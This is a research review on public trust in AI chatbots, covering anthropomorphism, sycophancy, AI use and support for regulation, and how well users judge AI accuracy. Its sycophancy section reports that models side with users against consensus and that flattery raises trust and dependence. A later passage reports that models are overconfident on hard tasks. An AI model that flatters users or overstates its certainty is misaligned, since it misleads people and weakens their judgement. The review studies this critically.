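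People judged by an AI system have even less control than employees who must use one. A job applicant can't edit the system's decision or try another system, and she may never learn why it rejected her. MIT Sloan (2025) describes a meta-analysis of 163 studies, with more than 80,000 participants, that helps explain when people object to being judged by AI. MIT's *How we really judge AI* reports that people preferred AI to a human only when they thought both that the AI was more capable and that the decision didn't need to consider them as individuals. They readily use AI to forecast share prices, for example, but often prefer a human doctor even when the AI's diagnosis is more accurate.

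Experience with a chatbot could persuade people that AI is capable, but it gives them little reason to change their minds about whether AI treats people as individuals. A woman who uses a chatbot every day to write her job applications may still want a human to read them, because a human might understand why she took two years off. Her objection is more about fairness than accuracy. The two conditions come from comparing different studies, though, so other differences between the studies could explain part of the pattern.

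### Human-likeness and flattery

Companies can also make people trust a chatbot more without making it more reliable, perhaps by making it seem human. *From Tools to Agents*, a meta-analysis of results from more than 119,000 people, includes human-likeness among the features that influence whether people accept AI, though accepting AI is not quite the same as trusting it.

Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, tested the effects of human-likeness in a setting where misplaced trust could lose people money. They had 1,256 people ask a chatbot how to invest their savings. They randomly varied whether the chatbot had a photograph of a person or a picture of a computer, was called David or a bot number, and wrote in a friendly or mechanical style. The friendly style made the chatbot seem more human, the photograph had a small effect in the same direction, and the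 name made no difference. None of these features significantly affected trust in the chatbot's competence or goodwill.

Yet participants who saw the chatbot as more human also trusted it more (correlations of 0.39 for competence and 0.59 for goodwill). Reani and colleagues conclude from such correlations that human-likeness lowers perceived risk by raising trust. The random assignment doesn't support this conclusion. People who are fond of chatbots may see them as more human and trust them more, whatever the design.

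The experiment also can't rule out that human-like design affects trust. The most human version scored only 0.57 points higher for human-likeness than the most mechanical one on a seven-point scale. If the correlation were entirely causal, that difference would raise trust in the chatbot's competence by about 0.12 points, and a study of this size would usually miss a change that small. A lifelike voice or a companion with a personality might have a larger effect than a photograph and a friendlier style.

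Flattery has a clearer effect. Researchers call a chatbot sycophantic when it agrees with users or praises them more than it should. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) began by measuring how common this was in 11 models, including GPT-4o, which is now old. The test used 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's readers had decided that the writer was in the wrong in every case, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases on average.

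Cheng and colleagues randomly assigned 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or one that disapproved of what they had done. After eight exchanges, people with the sycophantic chatbot felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted their chatbot more and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

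Another of their experiments, with imagined conflicts, shows that flattery can raise trust in worse advice. The researchers took the conflicts from forum posts, and other readers had judged the writers of those posts to be in the wrong. Participants trusted the source of the sycophantic reply more, even though it was the critical reply that matched this consensus. Across the two experiments, trust was 6% to 9% higher with flattery.

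Neither experiment included a neutral chatbot, so part of the gap may come from people losing trust in a chatbot that criticised them. The danger is much the same either way, because if people trust whichever chatbot agrees with them, a user could grow more confident in one over many pleasant conversations without learning whether its advice is good. People who already liked AI may be especially at risk, since in the experiment with imagined conflicts flattery did more to convince them that they were right.

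The imagined-conflict experiment also varied the tone of the replies, and a warm, human-like style had no significant overall effect on trust. Reani and colleagues found similar results with financial advice. Agreement therefore seems to matter more than friendliness. This makes the problem harder to solve, because a company could make its chatbot sound mechanical and still have it tell people what they want to hear.

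*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that in about 1.3% of the discussions it examined, people said flattery had damaged their trust in ChatGPT. One wrote, "I can't trust its evaluation." The figure counts only people who mentioned this, so many more may have had doubts.

People may choose flattery even when they don't think it gives them better advice. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), most participants who had a choice picked a sycophantic AI over more balanced ones. They chose it because it was easy to talk to and made them feel understood, rather than because it gave good advice. Frequent use of such a chatbot may therefore reflect enjoyment more than trust. Flattery could also reduce the number of users who quit after a bad first session, so a company that counts returning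 users may mistake the flattery for an improvement.

### Knowing how AI works

Using AI and understanding it may affect trust in opposite ways. For *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, Bouyzourn and Birch (2025) asked 115 students at the University of Edinburgh to rate their trust in ChatGPT from 1 to 5. Two-thirds of the students studied computer science.

| Group | Number of students | Average trust |
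|---|---|---|
| Used ChatGPT more than once a week | 75 | 3.43 |
| Used it less often | 40 | 2.85 |
| Felt they understood how language models work | 46 | 3.06 |
| Did not, or were unsure | 69 | 3.35 |

The gap in trust between frequent and infrequent users is about 0.6 standard deviations. The gap for understanding is half as large and only just statistically significant, so it could have lost significance if a few people had answered differently. Both gaps remained when Bouyzourn and Birch analysed use and understanding together.

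These results don't show that understanding AI makes people trust it less. The students judged their own understanding, and naturally sceptical students may be more likely to think they understand the technology. The San Diego students' trust in Copilot rose slightly after their lecture on how it works, though practice with the tool may have offset any loss of trust from learning about its limits.

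Learning about one specific weakness can lower trust immediately. Some people in the survey on invented information had not known that chatbots make things up, and they lost trust when they read an example in the questionnaire. One wrote that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure". The survey had no comparison group, but such an abrupt change is hard to attribute to anything else.

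Knowledge of the subject is different from knowledge of AI. In the investment experiment, people who thought they knew more about finance trusted the chatbot slightly more, but also saw more risk in following its recommendation. They may have been thinking of the risk of the investment itself, which remains however good the advice is.

The Edinburgh students also showed how frequent use can go with trust in the wrong things. Confidence in ChatGPT's ability to supply references was the strongest correlate of overall trust, although it was known to invent them. Bouyzourn and Birch interviewed a postgraduate who had begun to trust ChatGPT for gathering information, but trusted it less after looking up its references and finding that they did not exist. An undergraduate they interviewed had come to trust it more because, when he checked its answers, they were "accurate or close enough". Both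 students had checked its answers, which people who use it even more often may never do.

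## Whether using AI weakens support for regulating it

A person who finds a chatbot helpful may see less need for laws to control AI. Two randomised experiments from 2023 tested whether experience of AI changes what people want from the government. In Britain, people who had just used ChatGPT were less likely to want limits on AI. But in the United States, having an algorithm as a boss did not change what people thought of AI in public policy.

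### Half an hour with ChatGPT

In *Rage against the machine*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2025) gave three office tasks to 1,041 working-age British adults with ChatGPT accounts in July 2023. The tasks were to improve an email about a workplace dispute, judge how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answer questions about a complex passage. They randomly assigned 504 people to use ChatGPT and 537 to work without it, then asked everyone about AI, their jobs and the government's responsibilities. The typical participant finished in 28 minutes.

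Haslberger and colleagues predicted that using ChatGPT would make people more afraid of losing their jobs, more negative about AI and more supportive of help from the state. This follows a standard account of how automation affects politics, in which workers who see a machine do their job feel at risk and want the government to insure them. Their July 2024 manuscript reports the size of the effects, and only the third prediction came true.

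| Opinion | Effect of using ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| AI will benefit people like me; AI has more benefits than drawbacks | 5 to 8 points more agreement |
| AI seriously threatens humanity; the government should limit some forms of AI | 7 to 10 points less agreement |
| I will lose my job to technology, or to someone better at using it | No significant change |
| The government should ensure training for everyone who wants it | Clear increase |
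| The government should ensure jobs, and a decent living for the unemployed | Increases of borderline significance |

If half to three-quarters of people initially wanted limits, a drop of 7 to 10 percentage points is about 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations, or two to three times the average effect Lowe found for contact between people. Schmidt and colleagues' smaller experiment could easily have missed a change of this size.

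Only 30% of the British participants used ChatGPT every week, and 23% had an account but never used it. Haslberger and colleagues think complete beginners might have reacted more strongly, because even the comparison group already knew something about what ChatGPT could do. But people with an account are probably more receptive to AI than people who refuse to open one, so the result may not apply to the people most wary of AI. The researchers also asked about regulation only once, minutes after the tasks, so nobody knows whether participants still wanted fewer limits a week later.

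### Concern for others or for oneself

Participants wanted more help from the state even though they felt no more at risk. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that participants expected to benefit from AI themselves but worried about people who would not. Political scientists call such preferences sociotropic because they are based on what happens to society rather than to oneself. The researchers had not preregistered this explanation and say it needs a more direct test.

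The averages may understate how much self-interest explains the result. Fear of losing a job to someone with better technological skills did not change on average, but it rose in some groups and fell in others.

| Group | Thought this likely, without ChatGPT | Thought this likely, with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 8% | 10% |
| Women | 13% | 7% |
| University graduates | 11% | 8% |
| People without a degree | 6% | 14% |

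People without a degree became significantly more afraid, and their support for state help tended to rise more than graduates' did. Men's support for unemployment benefits rose by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale, while support fell by about the same amount among women, who had become less afraid. These changes fit the standard account, which predicts that people want more help from the state when their own fear grows and less when it shrinks. But support for government jobs rose about equally among men and women. Comparisons between subgroups are less reliable than the overall result.

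The support for training may have a simpler explanation. A person who has just found ChatGPT useful may want the government to pay for courses in using it, without thinking much about who will lose their job.

According to the manuscript's summary, using ChatGPT moved participants to the left and made them more supportive of progressive social policy in general. The published paper's summary reports only that it made them more supportive of "activating" policy, meaning measures such as training that prepare people for work. This was the strongest of the social policy results, so the narrower claim is the better one to rely on.

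The results may also be out of date. *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (2025), an account of the study by Haslberger's university, the University of St.Gallen, points out that few workplaces had adopted tools like ChatGPT by mid-2023 and that people may feel more at risk as companies use them more widely. The employees in North Carolina did become more worried about jobs during their weeks with Copilot.

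People who use AI may worry less about jobs in general but more about their own. According to EIG's *Peeling the AI Anxiety Onion*, American workers who don't use AI are 31 percentage points more likely than those who do to call it a threat to jobs. EIG suggests that using AI may act as exposure therapy by showing people what the technology can't do. But the British experiment did not find that using AI eased people's worries about their own jobs. In another American survey, workers who used generative AI put their chance of losing their job to AI within two years at 25%, compared with 20% for the average worker.

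### An algorithm as the boss

The American experiment began in February 2023 on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The researchers first surveyed workers on many topics, including whether an algorithm should replace human officials in decisions such as where to send police patrols, whom to release on parole and how to allocate food stamps. They then offered the workers two more jobs, cataloguing short texts for $1 and rating comments for $3. The second was advertised as suited to people good at seeing the bigger picture, and most workers would probably want it.

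Three days later, the researchers told each worker which job they had got and whether an algorithm or a member of staff called Daniel or Danielle had assessed them. The researchers had in fact chosen both at random. The work was the same whichever job they got, so any difference in how well they did it came from how they felt about the assignment. Four to seven days later, the researchers surveyed the workers again under the name of a different employer, to stop them connecting it with the earlier stages. Of the 2,375 people invited to this last survey, 1,502 completed it.

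Workers whose boss was an algorithm were less satisfied with their assignment and put less effort into the task than workers with a human boss. Some complained in writing, including one who objected that an algorithm "doesn't know me personally". Yet they supported algorithms in public policy as much as workers with a human boss did, whether the algorithm had given them the job they wanted or turned them down.

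The texts workers read during the task did change their views. The researchers randomly assigned them expert predictions to sort: some got mostly favourable predictions about AI, others mostly unfavourable ones, and the rest predictions about fashion. Days later, people who had read the favourable predictions about AI were more supportive of using it in government. They were 12 points more likely than people who had read about fashion to support using an algorithm in deciding where to step up enforcement against illegal construction. People who had read the unfavourable predictions were 8 points less likely than the fashion group to support this.

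The favourable comments persuaded sceptics as well as people who already liked the idea. But neither kind of comment had much effect on opinions about parole or restraining orders, where initial support for algorithms was lowest. People seem to have firmer views about whether a machine should decide someone's freedom than about whether it should plan building inspections.

### Why the two experiments differ

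The experiments differed in almost everything except the year.

| | British experiment | American experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Used ChatGPT and could judge its work | Received an assignment from an algorithm or a person |
| Question | Should the government limit some forms of AI? | Should algorithms replace officials in particular decisions? |
| Delay | Minutes | Minutes, then four to seven days |
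| Effect of the experience | Less support for limits | No detectable change |

The delay can't explain why the American workers' views stayed the same, because the researchers also asked about public policy straight after the task and found no effect of the algorithm then either. The study was also large enough for its estimates to rule out an effect as big as the one from reading favourable comments.

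The two results probably differ partly because the questions did. "Some forms of AI" could mean anything from a homework helper to a weapon, so people may answer according to their mood about AI in general, which half an hour with a useful chatbot can improve. A question about parole is more specific, which leaves less room for that mood to affect the answer. The American survey also didn't ask about regulation itself. A person could want human judges to decide on parole and still oppose new rules for AI companies, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other.

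The difference in roles may matter more, because it affected what people could learn. A British participant who pasted a clumsy email into ChatGPT could see whether the new version was better. An American worker who didn't get the $3 job learned that an algorithm had rejected her, but not whether it chose well, so she had no new evidence about how well an algorithm would allocate food stamps. The expert comments offered such evidence, and workers who read the favourable ones most often cited AI's accuracy as what convinced them.

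If this is right, people change their minds about policy when they learn something about what AI can do, whether by using it or reading about it, and merely encountering it is not enough. This would also explain why, in an experiment on AI and the environment, optimistic messages lowered support for regulation and pessimistic ones raised it. However, no experiment has yet varied role, question and delay separately, so this explanation is still a guess.

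A newer trial comes closer to comparing practical knowledge with information about risk. Betai and Chen registered *Generative AI, the Future of Work, and Policy Preferences* (2025), which plans to recruit 3,500 to 4,000 online workers and freelancers, mostly in low- and middle-income countries. Participants get a tutorial on using AI, one of five messages about its effects (such as lost jobs or lost privacy), or neither. The researchers then measure their support for regulation. With about 500 people in each of seven groups, the trial could detect an effect of about 0.2 standard deviations, similar to the British one. But the tutorial only teaches people how to use AI, so the trial won't show whether using it changes their support for regulation.

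### What users tell pollsters

Frequent users of AI are only slightly less likely than Americans overall to want more regulation of it. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey from October 2026, 62% of frequent users wanted more regulation, compared with 66% of all Americans. Even among people who said they loved the technology, 57% did. If regular use had the same effect as the British experiment and the effect built up over time, support among frequent users should be much lower.

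"All Americans" again includes the users, so the gap between users and everyone else is larger than 4 points. Navigator Research doesn't give a figure for everyone else, but its other results allow an estimate. Among frequent users, 40% were more hopeful than anxious about AI, compared with 11% of people who used it rarely or never and 27% of the whole sample. These figures imply that about 55% of the sample were frequent users. Support for more regulation among the remaining 45% must then have been about 71%.

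| | Frequent users | Rare users and non-users | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hopeful than anxious | 40% | 11% | 29 points |
| More anxious than hopeful | 26% | 58% | 32 points |
| Want more regulation | 62% | about 71% | about 9 points |

The gap in feelings about AI is more than three times the gap in support for regulating it. Many frequent users are evidently hopeful about AI and also want more regulation of it.

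However, asking people whether they want "more regulation" could hide some disagreement. A user who wants chatbots to carry a warning label and a non-user who wants to ban them would both answer "more". They might also have different ideas of how much regulation already exists. Frequent users might therefore want much weaker laws than other people do, even though nearly as many of them say they want more regulation.

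Some measures are so popular that the gap between users and non-users can only be limited. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University found that 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies. If half of Americans used AI, support among users would have to be at least 72%, even if every non-user was in favour.

Support for regulation has also grown as AI use has spread. Navigator Research found that the share of Americans who wanted more regulation of AI rose by six points between December 2025 and October 2026. Over the same period, the share who put AI among their top five priorities for the president and Congress tripled, from 7% to 21%. That is still far below the 61% who chose inflation and the cost of living, so politicians may feel less pressure to act than one would expect from the support for regulation.

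Conjointly, a company that sells survey research, asked about a much stronger measure, a pause on AI, in 14 surveys of about 500 Americans each between June 2023 and December 2025. Lee (2025), in *Americans are using AI, but they still don't trust it*, reports that 59% of people who had used ChatGPT agreed that governments must pause the advance of AI until there are ways to make it safe, compared with 61% of people who had not used it. Yet 44% of users thought software that uses AI was trustworthy, compared with 20% of non-users.

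These figures need some caution because Conjointly published them partly to advertise its tracking surveys and adjusted its samples to match the population only by age and gender. It also counted anyone who had tried ChatGPT even once as a user, which would shrink any difference between regular users and everyone else. The statement is also easy to agree with, because few people would say outright that AI should advance before it is safe. Still, Conjointly found a 24-point gap when it asked the same people about trust, so its definition of a user can't be the only reason the gap on a pause was so small.

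Frequent ChatGPT use rose from 11% to 23% over those two and a half years, while support for a pause fell from 64% to 59%. With samples of 500, a five-point drop could be due to chance.

### Trust, risk and the wish to slow AI down

Users and non-users may differ so little about regulation because support for it depends less on trust in AI than on how dangerous people think AI is. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers from 1,099 Americans to the 2023 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. The survey measured support for slowing AI development and for banning some advanced forms of AI, such as systems smarter than humans. It also asked how often people used AI systems and how often they came across news and stories about them. Bullock and colleagues averaged those two answers into a single measure of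 exposure, which therefore only partly reflects hands-on use.

People with more exposure to AI were less supportive of slowing it down. Each additional standard deviation of exposure was associated with 0.16 standard deviations less support, with age, gender, income, education, race and politics held constant. Exposure had no significant relationship with support for bans. When trust was also held constant, exposure was no longer associated with less support for a slowdown.

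The survey's figures show roughly how exposure and support for a slowdown are connected. In the table below, the first column of numbers shows how strongly exposure goes with each attitude, and the second shows how strongly that attitude goes with support for slowing AI among people who are otherwise alike. Multiplying the two gives the part of the connection that runs through the attitude.

| Attitude | Link with exposure | Link with support for slowing AI | Product |
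|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI systems | +0.49 | −0.18 | −0.09 |
| Trust in AI companies | +0.41 | −0.14 | −0.06 |
| Perceived risk | −0.11 | +0.49 | −0.05 |
| Trust in government to regulate AI | +0.26 | +0.16 | +0.04 |

Perceived risk has by far the strongest link with support for slowing AI, but people with a lot of exposure to AI see only slightly less risk than others. They trust AI much more, but trust has a weaker link with support for regulation. This matches Conjointly's surveys, in which users and non-users differed widely in trust but had similar views on a pause.

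The last row of the table shows a pattern in the other direction. People with more exposure to AI had more faith in the government's ability to regulate it, and people with that faith were more likely to want the government to act. A user who likes AI and also thinks the government could regulate it well has reasons both to oppose regulation and to support it.

The survey questioned everyone only once, so these links could reflect who chooses to use AI rather than the effect of using it. The British experiment shows that using AI can reduce support for limits on it, at least for a few minutes. But participants used ChatGPT for only half an hour, so we can't infer how much of the difference between people comes from years of use.

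People who use AI more may be more opposed to bans on particular kinds of AI. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), members of the public who used generative AI more were more opposed to banning AI systems that have experiences of their own, and thought such systems would be less dangerous. The AIMS survey had found no clear link between exposure to AI and support for bans, but it counted reading the news as exposure and combined three different bans in one score.

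Companies with a lot of AI experience are another exception. *Managing the artificial intelligence revolution*, a survey of managers in Danish firms, found that firms with extensive experience of AI were more likely to oppose regulating it but also more likely to express concern about it. The cost of complying with new rules is a likelier reason for their opposition than reassurance from familiarity, since they were more concerned than other firms. They also preferred education and training to compensation for people who lose out, which resembles what the British participants wanted after using ChatGPT.

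### A parallel from contact between people

Research on human groups suggests that pleasant contact between them could weaken demands for political change. Most of this research concerns whether contact makes members of powerful groups less prejudiced, but critics asked how it affects the less powerful. A Black worker who gets on well with white colleagues might start to see discrimination as less of a problem and care less about laws against it. Psychologists call this the "ironic" effect of contact, because a method meant to help disadvantaged groups would make them less likely to demand equality.

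Reimer and Sengupta (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of the "Ironic" Effects of Intergroup Contact*, pooled 98 studies of 213,085 people from disadvantaged groups. Those who had more contact with an advantaged group perceived slightly less injustice (a correlation of −0.07) and were slightly less supportive of policies to repair it, such as affirmative action (also −0.07). The result on policy support comes from only 14 studies with 13,703 people, and Reimer and Sengupta estimate that a quarter of such studies would find *more* support among people with more contact.

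A correlation of −0.07 corresponds to about 46% of people with contact supporting a policy, compared with about 54% of people without contact, if the two groups are the same size. Most of the results on AI are also small when converted to the same scale.

| Source | What it compares | Approximate correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Reimer and Sengupta | Contact and support for reparative policy | −0.07 |
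| Haslberger and colleagues | Using ChatGPT and support for limits on AI | −0.1 |
| Navigator Research | Frequent use and support for more regulation | −0.1 |
| Lee | Any use of ChatGPT and support for a pause | −0.02 |
| Bullock and colleagues | Exposure and support for slowing AI | −0.21 |

The similar size doesn't mean that the same process is at work. Nearly all the studies of human groups are surveys in which people reported their own contact, and Reimer and Sengupta found another explanation for their result. People who have a lot of good contact tend to have less bad contact, and bad contact goes with a stronger sense of injustice. When the researchers took bad contact into account, good contact no longer went with less support for change. People with more good contact may therefore support change less because they have fewer hostile encounters to remind them of discrimination, not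 because friendly contact makes them complacent.

Similarly, AI users might want less regulation because they like their chatbot, or because few of them have lost money or been publicly embarrassed by one of its mistakes. The surveys above didn't measure bad experiences separately, so their results can't separate these two explanations. The American experiment did assign a bad experience at random, when the algorithm denied some workers the better-paid job, and those workers did not turn against AI in public policy. But missing out on $2 is much less serious than a wrongful arrest or a refused mortgage.

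The parallel is also weak because the ironic effect depends on disadvantaged people getting to know members of the group that holds power. A chatbot takes orders from its user, and the power lies with the company that built it, whose staff the user never meets. People seem able to distinguish chatbots from the companies behind them. Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) reports that 77% of Americans used AI in December 2025, while in closely fought congressional districts the following July, 65% had an unfavourable view of AI companies. Many people must therefore be using products from companies they dislike, and that dislike is a good reason to want laws restraining those companies.

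The parallel fails most clearly on help for people who lose out. In the human studies, contact was associated with less support for policies that compensate a group for its disadvantages. In the British experiment, using ChatGPT reduced support for limits on AI but clearly raised support for retraining. Support for ensuring the unemployed a decent living, the experiment's closest measure to compensation, rose slightly if at all.

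## Whether experienced users judge an AI's accuracy better

Using a chatbot for years can change how much people trust it without making them better at judging its accuracy, because what they learn depends on what they find out about its answers. The postgraduate in Edinburgh who looked up ChatGPT's references found that it had invented them. A classmate who used it just as often but never looked up the references would have had no reason to change her mind.

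### What it takes to learn from use

Experience can improve users' judgement of an AI if they learn whether its answers were right while they still remember why they trusted or doubted each one. The system they use later must also be similar, or what they learned won't apply.

Programming usually meets these conditions. A programmer who asks for code that sorts a list of customers can run it and see within a minute whether the list is in order. If she guessed that the code would work, she also learns whether she was right, and she may get such feedback dozens of times a week. But running code reveals only some of its faults. Code that sorts the list correctly today may fail on a name with an accent or expose the customers' addresses, and she will count it as a success until she discovers the fault.

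Medical advice is much harder to learn from. A man with a sore back asks a chatbot what to do, follows its stretching routine and feels better six weeks later. Many sore backs get better anyway, so his recovery is weak evidence that the routine worked, but he will probably give the chatbot the credit. Legal advice has the added problem of delay. A tenant who asks a chatbot whether a clause in her lease is enforceable may learn the answer only if her landlord takes her to court, perhaps three years later. Most leases never end up in court, so if the chatbot was wrong, she will probably never find out.

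AI also removes a warning sign that people use to judge their own work. Someone who struggles with a problem has reason to doubt her solution, but a chatbot answers hard and easy questions with the same fluency. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes research suggesting that instant, fluent answers weaken the sense of difficulty that normally prompts people to check themselves. It lists lack of feedback as one reason users evaluate their work superficially.

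### Frequent users who recognise AI writing

Some frequent users have learned a lot about how AI writes. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid nine people to read articles and say whether a person or an AI had written each one. Half of the articles came from American newspapers and magazines, and GPT-4o wrote the other half with the same titles and subtitles.

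| | Rarely or never used AI for writing | Often used AI for writing |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 4 | 5 |
| AI articles correctly identified | 57% | 93% |
| Human articles mistaken for AI | 52% | 3% |
| Average confidence, out of 5 | 4.03 | 4.39 |

The inexperienced readers were barely better than chance but nearly as confident as the experienced ones. They had plausible but wrong theories, such as that correct grammar was a sign of a human writer, although people make more grammatical mistakes than AI does. The experienced readers knew which words AI overused at the time, such as "testament" and "crucial". Over five rounds with 300 articles, some of which the researchers had altered to evade detection, the five experienced readers' majority verdict was wrong only once.

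The experienced readers probably learned from feedback they had before the study, since Russell and colleagues never told any of the readers which answers were right. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a draft knows that ChatGPT wrote it, so every draft is a correctly labelled example of AI writing. People rarely have such good evidence for other judgements about AI.

The study tested few readers, and they differed in more than their experience with AI. One of the first five people tested edited AI-generated text every day and scored almost perfectly, so the researchers recruited four more with similar backgrounds. People who edit and write copy for a living may be unusually attentive readers, whether or not they use AI. Recognising an AI's style is also a different skill from knowing when its statements are false, so an editor could tell that AI wrote an article about heart disease without knowing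 whether its advice is sound.

### Programmers who thought AI had made them faster

Programmers can misjudge AI even though they get quick feedback on its code. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with models that are now old.

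Before starting, the developers expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had shortened them by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI.

The developers forecast quite well how long individual tasks would take, with correlations of 0.64 with the actual times when they could use AI and 0.59 when they could not. But they misjudged how much difference AI made. Ordinary work doesn't reveal this, because a developer who fixes a fault with AI can't fix the same fault again without it to compare the times. Some developers also said that working with AI took less effort, which might make a task feel shorter than it was.

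The slowdown was specific to these developers and tools. The developers knew their projects extremely well, which left less for AI to add, and the projects were large and had high standards. The measurement of the slowdown was also imprecise, with a plausible range of 2% to 39%. But even a 2% slowdown would mean the developers' own estimate was more than 20 percentage points too favourable.

By late 2025, the developers' belief that AI saved them a fifth of their time may have become roughly true. In February, METR (2026) reported on a second experiment with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial and 4% less for the 47 new ones, though both ranges of plausible values included no effect. So a developer who had held this belief since early 2025 could have gone from badly wrong to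 about right without learning anything, because the tools had improved.

METR considers the new figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the benefit of AI. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour, and some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. The experiment therefore often left out the people and tasks AI could help most.

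Developers may still know which tasks AI will help with most. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis of the second experiment, estimated a speedup of 6% overall but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If that difference is real, developers could predict to some extent where AI would help more, even though their estimates of the average benefit had been far off.

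Knowing about past mistakes might make people more cautious. In May, METR (2026) surveyed people about their use of AI, and the typical respondent reported working three times as fast with it. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group for how much AI had increased the value of their work. METR suspects its staff had the earlier trial in mind. They may also do work that AI helps with less, so it is unclear whether their lower estimates are more accurate.

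### Test-takers who overrated their answers

Using AI on a series of questions can even make people's estimates of its accuracy worse. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (2024), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues gave 246 Americans 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test. Participants had to consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o) at least once on each problem. They estimated their own score and ChatGPT's before and after the test.

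| Score out of 20 | Estimate before | Estimate after | Actual average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant using ChatGPT | 15.96 | 16.50 | 12.98 |
| ChatGPT alone | 16.54 | 17.74 | 13.65 |

Both estimates were too high at the start and rose further after 20 problems. The estimates for ChatGPT alone vary more than is possible on a 20-question test, so a few people probably typed impossible scores. Fernandes and colleagues also divided participants into four groups by score. In the two groups without this problem, estimates of ChatGPT's score still rose by 1.2 and 1.7 points.

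The likely explanation is that participants saw 20 convincing answers and did not find out which were wrong. They were only slightly more confident in their correct answers (82 out of 100) than in their incorrect ones (77). Even the 22 people in the top group, who all scored 16, thought they had got nearly 18.

AI did help them, since people who had taken the same test without it in an earlier study averaged only 9.45. But participants with ChatGPT scored slightly lower than ChatGPT did alone, which suggests that they sometimes rejected a right answer or accepted a wrong one that it would not usually give. Steyvers and colleagues found something similar with older models. When people changed the AI's answer to a multiple-choice question, their new answer was right 33% of the time, while the AI's had been right 39% of the time.

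Participants who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly overestimated their test scores slightly more (a correlation of 0.21), but did no better on the test. Those who rated themselves better at using AI in practice estimated their scores about as accurately as those who rated themselves lower. Because participants rated themselves, the correlation may partly reflect people who think highly of all their abilities.

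Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* reports that participants in a second experiment were overconfident even when promised extra pay for judging their performance accurately. Most participants rarely sent ChatGPT more than one message per question, and they often pasted in the problem and accepted the answer. That gave them few chances to notice a contradiction or a weak argument.

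A small study in Germany measured overconfidence among heavy AI users. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a technical university three times over six months, as the share who used AI daily rose from 52% to 96%. The survey included four maths problems. Accuracy fell from 95% on the easiest to 48% on the hardest, where belief that the answer was correct exceeded accuracy by about 35 points.

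This shows that daily users can be seriously overconfident, but not that use caused the overconfidence or failed to reduce it. The three surveys had 21, 36 and 23 participants, some of whom joined or left between surveys, and there was no comparison group. The researchers also asked only people who had used ChatGPT on a problem whether they thought their solution was correct, but marked the answers of people who hadn't used it too, so part of the 35-point gap may come from comparing different people.

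### Adding the feedback that use leaves out

If people misjudge AI because they seldom see its mistakes, telling them about its mistakes should help. In the 18-day study of financial predictions, people's reliance on the algorithm moved in the right direction, which gives this idea some support. But the study doesn't show how closely their expectations came to match the algorithm's accuracy.

Feedback on people's own thinking seems to improve their judgement less. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports an experiment with 704 people. Some worked without AI, some with it, and others with AI plus feedback on their thinking, a reward for effort, or both. The feedback reduced how much people handed over to the AI, but it did not significantly improve their predictions of their scores on a six-question test or their ability to tell which of their answers were right. All five groups slightly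 underestimated their scores, by between 0.5 and 0.9 questions.

The group without AI averaged about 75% on the measure of discrimination that Steyvers and colleagues used, applied here to people's confidence in their own answers. People who used AI on the law-school test, in the experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, typically scored around 60%, not far above guessing. The questions and participants differed, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the idea that people judge an answer better when they have worked it out themselves.

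An AI could also help people judge its accuracy by expressing uncertainty. Steyvers and colleagues had models begin some answers with phrases such as "I am not sure", and people's confidence fell accordingly. When the researchers selected the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates of its accuracy were closer to the truth and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, without needing any experience with AI.

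Current models' confidence isn't a reliable guide to their accuracy. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' confidence exceeds their accuracy on average. They are most overconfident on hard tasks and are underconfident on the easiest ones. A user who takes a chatbot's stated confidence at face value will therefore trust it too much on hard questions, where it is more likely to be wrong.

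Another approach is to have a separate AI look for problems. *Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) tested a browser tool that uses one company's model to review answers from another company's chatbot. It flags problems such as unjustified certainty, possibly made-up claims and flattery. The 45 participants used chatbots for at least an hour a day. The tool recorded problems without showing them for one week, then displayed warnings the next. It flagged about 44% of answers in both weeks.

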